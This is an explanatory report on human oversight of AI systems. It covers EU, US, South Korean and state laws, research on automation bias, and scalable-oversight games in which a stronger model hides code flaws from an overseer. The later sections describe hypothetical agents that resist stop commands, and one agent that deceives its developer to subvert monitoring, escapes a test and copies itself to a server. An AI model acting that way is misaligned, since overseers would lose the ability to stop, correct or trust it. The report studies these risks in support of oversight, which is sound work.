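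Experts would also need to know what the right decision was. Suppose the developer of a hiring system considers a result unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the developer's measure, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer may reasonably see no discrimination. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the developer's threshold. If she lets the result stand, a court would struggle to tell whether her decision reflected bias or a defensible judgment.

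Some systems will escape these duties entirely. Article 6(3) lets a developer decide, without prior review by an authority, that a system in a listed sensitive area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. A developer can rely on the ground that the system does not replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support people can still sway them, a problem that Article 14 recognises. Credit scoring should not escape the duties this way, because the Act treats systems that profile people as high-risk regardless.

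### Late standards and a later start

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14's general language into requirements an engineer can follow. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, including standards for human oversight. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards will therefore largely determine what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

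The standards are late. In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier found no published standard on awareness of automation bias, and Corrêa and colleagues reported that the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting its separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules themselves through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, the delay was due to missing standards and guidance, and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

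| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| In listed sensitive areas, such as credit, hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| In products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but many systems will remain exempt from them after these dates. If a developer put a system on the market before its start date, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A bank could buy a credit system in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties for it, provided that the developer had sold the first copy by November 2027 and had not significantly changed the design since. Developers rebuild credit models from time to time, so fewer systems should be exempt as the years pass.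 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The delay also gives standard writers a chance to deal with automation bias properly. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research, so that developers and deployers have to keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be best, though they expect little support for such an expensive requirement. A cheaper option is a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. It would make inspections easier, but a deployer could complete it without learning how many errors its own reviewers miss.

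### The United States and South Korea

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train and assess the people who operate these systems, provide suitable human oversight, and offer those affected a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, though senior officials can grant waivers.

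The memorandum is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. A system can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. But the memorandum does not bind private companies, and it lets each agency judge what oversight is suitable.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires private companies to arrange for people to manage and supervise high-impact AI in areas that include loan screening and hiring. Companies must also manage risks, protect users and keep records of the measures they take. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act itself has the same weakness as the European rules, because it doesn't specify how well the human supervisor must perform. However, South Korean companies already have a duty to provide oversight, while the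 equivalent duty for European companies has not yet taken effect.

### A credit decision in 30 seconds

Suppose a bank buys a new credit system in 2028, after the AI Act's duties have begun to apply. The system scores each application and recommends approving or refusing the loan. A former loan officer reviews every recommendation and has 30 seconds for each, or 840 cases in a seven-hour day. Reading a file properly takes her ten minutes, so she could check only 42 a day that way, and the bank would need 20 reviewers to do what it now assigns to one.

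| Duty | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Probably. The screen shows the score, the main reasons for it and an override button. |
| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Yes, if a warning is enough. Doubtful, if the warning has to work. |
| A competent overseer (Article 26(2)) | She has the competence, training and authority. Whether she has the "necessary support" is open to dispute. |
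| Monitoring (Article 26(5)) | Yes, if the bank follows the financial-services rules on internal governance. |
| Logs (Article 26(6)) | Yes. The bank keeps them with its other financial records. |
| Telling applicants (Article 26(11)) | Yes. The application form has a notice. |
| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR Article 22) | Disputed. The bank says that a human decides. |

A self-employed translator with an irregular income applies for a loan, and the system treats two months of low income as a sign that she can't repay. Her bank statements show steady earnings over the year, but the reviewer would need several minutes to find that out. The reviewer confirms the refusal without checking. The system's error rate is within the range stated in the manual, and the reviewer had full authority to overrule the system.

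The bank may have broken no rule. A regulator's best argument under the AI Act is probably that 30 seconds per file is not "necessary support". The bank would answer that Article 26(3) leaves staffing decisions to deployers. The regulator's case would be stronger if the developer's manual had required ten minutes per file, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, but a developer that sells its product as a way to save labour has little reason to include that requirement.

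The GDPR might restrict the bank where the AI Act does not. If the reviewer's approval is only a formality, the refusal counts as an automated decision. The bank may still be allowed to automate the decision if this is necessary for the loan contract and the translator can ask for human intervention and contest the refusal. She would then get a second human review, which helps only if the second reviewer has more time than the first.

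Neither law expressly requires the bank to find out how many wrong refusals its reviewer catches. The bank could measure this by adding files with known errors to her queue and counting the ones she stops, as researchers do in experiments on overseers. Article 27 does require the bank to describe its oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, but the bank could describe the 30-second review accurately without knowing whether it works. The EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire for the assessment.

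If the translator sues for her losses, she will have to show who was at fault and how the fault led to the refusal. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made this easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The faults it listed included a developer's failure to design a system that people could oversee effectively. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did.

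The translator might have lost her case even under the directive, since the developer had built an adequate screen and the bank had followed the manual. But she could have obtained the time stamps through a disclosure order. Without such an order, she can still seek compensation under the GDPR or national law if she can show that the woman who confirmed the refusal never had time to read the file.

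## Do human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes?

The bank's reviewer confirmed the translator's refusal after 30 seconds, which is too little time for a careful check. But a longer review might not have reversed the refusal. Over decades of studying people who supervise machines, psychologists and engineers have repeatedly found that supervisors both accept wrong outputs and overrule correct ones.

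Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things an overseer might achieve. Handover means taking over when the system fails. Error detection means noticing a bad output and overriding it. Synergy means correcting bad outputs and leaving good ones alone so reliably that the overseer and the system do better together than either would alone. Oversight laws depend mainly on error detection, but the largest reviews of the evidence measure synergy.

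### The assumption behind oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green found that the vast majority of research suggests otherwise, and that people cannot reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility.

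Green also objected that officials who believe a caseworker will catch the mistakes may adopt a tool they would otherwise reject, and that the agency and the vendor then have someone else to blame for the harm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing because a vendor advertises a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does or whether it helps. Green would require the agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works and to win public approval before using the algorithm.

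Green wrote before chatbots and agents were widely used, and much of his evidence came from risk scores and other statistical tools. Later research covers newer systems and measures the size of the problem.

### Do people and AI perform better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well a task was done by people alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

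People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI system (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the system alone when the system outperformed people (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the review used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI advice 69%. So for every 100 hotel reviews, people wrongly overruled the system four more times than they corrected it. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the system alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are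 good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

An overseer starts to make results worse at about the point where the system begins to outperform her, which is bad news for oversight of very capable systems. However, the experiments measured average performance and counted most mistakes equally. A supervisor who wrongly delays 20 benefit payments by a day and prevents one family's eviction has lowered the agency's accuracy, but the agency may still want to keep her. The averages also don't show how many of the system's errors people caught, because a low score could come from missed errors or from needless overrides.

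Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is more negative than the 2024 result, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so it does not show that newer AI has made the problem worse. That figure also rests on just 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI alone.

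AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The results agree with the earlier manual review, which makes the overall pattern more credible than the automated method would on its own.

### Overseers of a biased system

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, came closer to the situation the AI Act covers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For each of 12 pairs of real people, they chose which one to "hire" or "lend to". The people in the pairs had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan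 or keep the money.

The researchers trained simple statistical models, called random forests, to predict how the applicants would perform. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out. Some professionals got advice from the generic version, some from the fair one, and some decided alone.

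The overseers were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The researchers had told the people using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A developer might give such a warning to comply with the AI Act's rule on awareness of automation bias, but here it made no measurable difference to how often people followed the advice. The fair version reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because overseers overrode it to suit their own preferences.

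But the professionals may have had a reason to follow biased advice. They earned more if the person they chose performed well, and the generic models had scored higher in the researchers' accuracy checks (about 91% against 85%). Their choices may reflect self-interest as much as inattention. A bank's employees face similar incentives, and participants said in later interviews and workshops that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A law that relies on employees to stop discrimination would have to address that pressure as well as inattention.

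People can do better when they have a task of their own. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than an algorithm's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the algorithm's suggestions, then searched for more candidates themselves. These recruiters were adding people to a list, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants had to choose between two. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, although other features of those studies could explain the difference.

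### Professionals at work

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites the experiment as evidence that radiologists at every level of experience are prone to automation bias.

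*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more hopeful result. The paper is a field study of call workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of suspected mistreatment to investigate. A statistical model gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family and could see that the score did not fit.

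Records from other workplaces are harder to interpret. The EDPS cites an outside audit of VioGén, a system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have trusted it blindly or agreed after careful thought, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The Allegheny researchers could tell the difference because they knew which scores were wrong.

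### Why overseers miss errors

An overseer with automation bias may follow a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it, or may fail to look for a problem because the system hasn't flagged one. Both habits save effort and rarely do harm if the system is usually right, so they are hard to break.

Explaining a recommendation to people does not reliably help them, and it can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients with advice from a machine-learning system. Their accuracy fell when the advice was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but the researchers could not establish that the explanations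 were the cause.

Oversight is also difficult when errors are rare. Suppose an AI agent that decides benefits claims makes one serious mistake in every 1,000. Its overseer catches 90% of those mistakes and wrongly objects to 5% of the correct decisions. Over 1,000 claims she will raise about 51 objections, and 50 of them will be wrong. Her manager will see that she is nearly always wrong when she disagrees with the agent. She may then object less often and miss more of the real errors. Her attention is also likely to fade, since people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens.

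Time pressure makes overseers even less likely to catch an AI system's mistakes. Searching for evidence against a recommendation takes longer than accepting it, so a hurried reviewer drops the search first. Employers set the pace of work in most offices, and they often buy the system to increase it.

Overseers also lose skills they no longer practise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Automation gives the operator less practice, but the operator must still take over in the hardest moments. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on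 board died. The EDPS attributes this partly to the pilots' reliance on automation and their lack of training in flying without it.

There is some evidence that the same thing happens with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths called adenomas. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If the effect is real, however, a hospital that relies on its doctors to check the AI is slowly making them less able to do so.

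### Blame without control

After an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. US investigators also faulted Uber for not adequately ensuring that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since she had a duty to watch the road and was able to brake. But Uber had given her a job that consisted mostly of waiting, and psychologists could have predicted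 that a driver would eventually stop watching.

The bank's reviewer is a clearer case, because the bank decided how little time she got for each file. If the bank disciplines her over the translator's loan, it will be treating a staffing decision as a personal failing, and it will learn nothing about the other 839 files she reviewed that day.

### When the system is an agent

An AI agent that works on a computer can ask its user's permission before each risky step, such as deleting a file or sending a message. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of such requests. Users were not necessarily careless, since most of the requests were presumably harmless, but someone who clicks "approve" dozens of times a day has little reason to read each request closely. Anthropic responded by adding an optional mode in which a second AI system screens the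 actions, which spares users the interruptions but also removes them from most of the decisions.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that better-designed requests would not solve the problem. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she reads only a monthly summary, she may discover that the agent has been turning away journalists for weeks. Each refusal was trivial, and the harm was visible only when the refusals were viewed together.

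They propose that she exercise most of her control before the agent starts, by writing what they call a normative agenda: rules, limits, values, and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. For example, she might forbid the agent to mention unpublished results, let it decline routine invitations, and require it to forward her anything from a journalist. While the agent is running, she intervenes only in the cases she picked out in advance. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda.

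The idea comes partly from research on how people supervise industrial machinery. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the result. People do worst at monitoring, so Baum and colleagues shift effort to planning beforehand and learning afterwards. Managers do something similar when they delegate to staff. But a new employee picks up an organisation's unwritten rules from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she understands why they matter. An agent may not absorb those rules, so its user has to write them down.

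This is a sensible division of labour, but it still requires the user to foresee what could go wrong, and the agent to interpret her rules as she meant them and then obey them. Baum and colleagues accept that the agenda can fail at each of these points, or because nobody inspects the logs properly. A limit is much stronger if software outside the agent enforces it. An agent without access to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, however it interprets its instructions, as long as the barrier holds.

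Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. That is reasonable for a company director who chose the agent and can afford to test it. But it would create another moral crumple zone if applied to a junior employee whose employer gave her the agent with its settings fixed.

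### Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

Some researchers hope that AI can help oversee AI. A person would trust a modestly capable system to check a stronger one, which would then check one stronger still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would work.

One study treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent, and had AI models play both sides in four games. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a program and the overseer tries to find it. In Debate, the overseer argues for the right answer and the opponent for a wrong one in front of a judge. In Mafia, a party game, players try to identify the liars among them. Wargames simulates a conflict.

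The researchers measured the skill gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one she loses. The researchers rated each model's general ability and, separately, its skill at each side of each game, then fitted a curve relating the two. A little more general ability doesn't improve the play of very weak models, which can't play the game at all, or of very strong ones, which already play it as well as possible. Between those levels, skill rises roughly in a straight line.

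From these curves they calculated the chance that oversight succeeds against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for intermediate overseers where these help:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Human overseers are less likely to catch an AI system's mistakes as the gap between their capabilities and the system's grows. Adding intermediate overseers makes the gap at each step smaller, but every step has to work. If two steps each work 70% of the time, independently of each other, both work only 49% of the time.

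These estimates come from simplified games with 2025 models, so they are not the odds of controlling a real system. The differences between the games may be more useful than the numbers. An overseer who only has to argue for the truth does far better than one who has to find a flaw that a cleverer opponent has hidden. A company could therefore require a powerful system to produce work in a form that is easy to check. But even in Debate, the overseer failed almost half the time, and no regulator would accept that rate for a dangerous system.

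### Which conditions could a law inspect?

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that many of these failures come from bad arrangements. The Allegheny call workers did catch errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does, and access to the relevant information. She also needs self-control, so that she can act on her own judgment and is not too tired or intimidated to do so, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks the oversight is for.

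All four can fail in practice, as cases in the EDPS report show. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, the welfare agency's Robodebt scheme sent people automated demands for money between 2016 and 2019. Employees had the power to check the demands, but many processed them without proper review because the agency's targets rewarded the number of notices they issued.

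A law can deal with some of these conditions more easily than others.

| Condition | What a law could require | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An override and a stop control that the overseer may use without permission | Use both on the working system |
| Access to information | The evidence behind each output, and enough time to read it | Work through sample files and compare the time needed with the logs |
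| Self-control | Limits on caseloads and shifts, and no penalty for a reasonable override | Check rosters and disciplinary records, and interview staff in private |
| Fitting intentions | No targets or bonuses that reward agreement or speed alone | Read the targets and pay rules |

Causal power is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can test whether a stop button works. She can't see reviewers' intentions, but she can see what their employers pay them to do, which would have been enough to raise concern in the Robodebt case. Self-control is harder to inspect than causal power but easier than intentions. A limit on caseloads is easy to enforce, but a reviewer with plenty of time may still defer to the machine.

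The EDPS recommends several measures beyond these minimum conditions. Reviewers could record their own judgment before seeing the system's. Training could include examples of the system failing, which research suggests reduces automation bias. A second person could check important decisions, ideally without knowing what the first decided. But extra reviewers can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

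A regulator could also test overseers as the bank could have tested its own reviewer, by slipping files with known errors into the normal work. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and tells the screener straight away whether she caught or missed them. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep overseers alert, but it would also let an inspector measure what share of the planted errors they catch.

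The test can be small. If a reviewer must catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors to pass, someone who catches 95% of errors would pass about 92% of the time, while someone who catches 70% would pass about 4% of the time. The inspector would also have to count objections to correct files, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. To test for discrimination, the inspector could plant pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, because the kind of bias the Joint Research Centre studied is rarely visible in a single decision.

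Such a test would meet the conditions for justified trust if the regulator chose the files and could suspend the system when reviewers failed. ZEW (2023), a German institute for economic research, argued in a policy brief on the draft AI Act that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests find that it fails to prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that the law should require such tests. The final Act does not expressly require them.

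Planting errors to test reviewers works only where somebody knows the right answer. An inspector can add a miscalculated benefit award to a caseworker's queue. But if a system designs experiments or finds software flaws better than any expert available to her, she can plant only errors so simple that the system would never make them. Reviewers might catch these every time and still miss the mistakes that matter. For such systems, a regulator would have to rely more on limits that hold whether or not an overseer notices a mistake.

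## What must the developers of the most capable models show about control?

Developers are best placed to set such limits, because they train the models, decide which tools the models can use and choose when to release them. For several years they did this under safety policies they wrote themselves and could change at will. The European Union and three US states have since passed binding rules for companies that build frontier models. The EU's rules have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start a year later.

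All four sets of rules require developers to plan for the danger of losing control, but none specifies how much control is enough.

### Europe's duty to assess and reduce risks

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model should not be included.

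Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's recitals give examples of systemic risks, including problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models.

Article 55 does not explain how to meet these requirements, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which can happen without anyone being hurt.

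A company that signs the chapter agrees to work through several steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that sorts each risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the answer is yes.
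5. It sends a report with its reasons to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

The chapter also treats a model that tries to copy itself outside the company as a kind of insider threat, and asks signatories to guard against it. Outside evaluators must also test signatories' models, with some exceptions.

The developer chooses its own criteria for step three, so the objection that Laux and colleagues raised to the draft rules for high-risk systems could also apply. But here the AI Office can disagree with the developer, request documents, test the model itself and require further safeguards. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Article 55 also requires developers to mitigate risks, so a company that follows a weak framework may still be breaking the law.

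Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

### What California requires when a model could evade control

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a much narrower law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), called it "a very light-touch approach". To win over opponents, lawmakers had dropped a requirement for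 independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

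The fullest duties fall on large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. To deal with the danger of a model evading control, a large developer must:

- publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them and applies safeguards;
- explain in that framework how it manages risks from its own use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight;
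- follow the framework, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and disclose how far outsiders were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents.

The duties on internal use fill a gap, because a developer can work with its most capable model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. But lawmakers removed the assessments of internal use from the documents developers must publish, so only officials see the summaries.

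SB 53 also never defines "loss of control", and counts it as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test, copies itself to a rented server and runs there for a week before its developer finds it. If nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it. The developer would have to report it if the agent had deceived the developer to subvert its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped through an existing security gap without deceiving the developer would not meet that description. The escape would clearly be among the risks that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess.

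### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also started with a stricter bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) removed the prohibition by replacing the original text with a close copy of California's law.

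Hochul had a point, since a developer could not have known in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable. But the amendment removed the standard, even though courts routinely apply a standard of reasonableness to doctors and engineers and a regulator could have issued guidance on what it meant for AI.

The amended Act still goes further than California's in two ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, whereas California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, that can write rules. The office can ask for more information, such as a developer's plans for after an incident, but the Act does not expressly let it set a minimum level of safety.

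Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) otherwise follows California's law closely. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor's fee but can't make it depend on the result.

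The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on framework and transparency duties. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The audit could expose a developer that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate or whether the model is under control. State officials receive the report with the redactions that the Act permits, so they may know less than the auditor.

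Employees are another source of information that the developer does not fully control. California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Both states also require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly describes this as something Illinois adds to California's SB 53. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

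### Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough?

The table compares the four sets of rules. The entries for the states describe the duties of large developers.

| Rules | Who is covered | How they define loss of control | What developers must write, report or have audited | Who judges whether it is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (Code) | Framework, report on each model, incident reports, outside tests with exceptions | The developer first, but the AI Office can overrule it |
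| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | No definition. "Evading the control" of the developer or user counts if it could contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Framework, report on each model, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, but with a framework "in detail" | The developer, though a state office can demand more information |
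| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer. The auditor judges compliance |

As an example of the last column, suppose a developer sends its new agent 100 stop commands during realistic work, and the agent delays or avoids stopping three times. The developer's framework allows release if the failure rate is below 5%, so the developer releases the agent. If users then send 10,000 stop commands a day and the rate stays the same, the agent will delay or avoid stopping 300 times a day.

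In California, the developer must describe how it set its threshold, summarise its assessment and keep to the 5% limit. Officials in New York could object if the description lacked detail. The Illinois auditor would check that the developer had applied the limit. None of them has clear authority to say that 5% is too high. In the EU, the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why a 5% failure rate was acceptable and what margin for error it had left, and the Office could insist on a stricter limit.

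A state can at least enforce the developer's own promise. Before these laws, a company that broke its safety policy mostly risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue it for failing to follow its framework, and under the bill the Illinois General Assembly considered, Illinois can also penalise a company that skips its audit. But enforcement gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a commitment to a 5% limit.

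SB 53 might even allow a developer to skip testing for resistance to shutdown. According to the Assembly committee, the law requires companies to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could write that it considers the danger remote and does not test for it. That would probably comply if the company held this view in good faith and on reasonable grounds, since the law prohibits materially misleading statements about risk.

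These rules therefore do little to ensure the first two conditions for justified trust, because the developer chooses both how specific its claim is and which test to use. Illinois will do more for the third condition, an independent channel, but an auditor's confirmation that a company ran a weak test does not strengthen the test.

### Promises that no court can enforce

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. A June 2026 executive order dealt with testing frontier models before release. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and they generally cannot require a private company to hand over a model unless a statute authorizes it. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release its model before testing is finished, without breaking any law. A developer that hopes to sell to the government may still want to cooperate.

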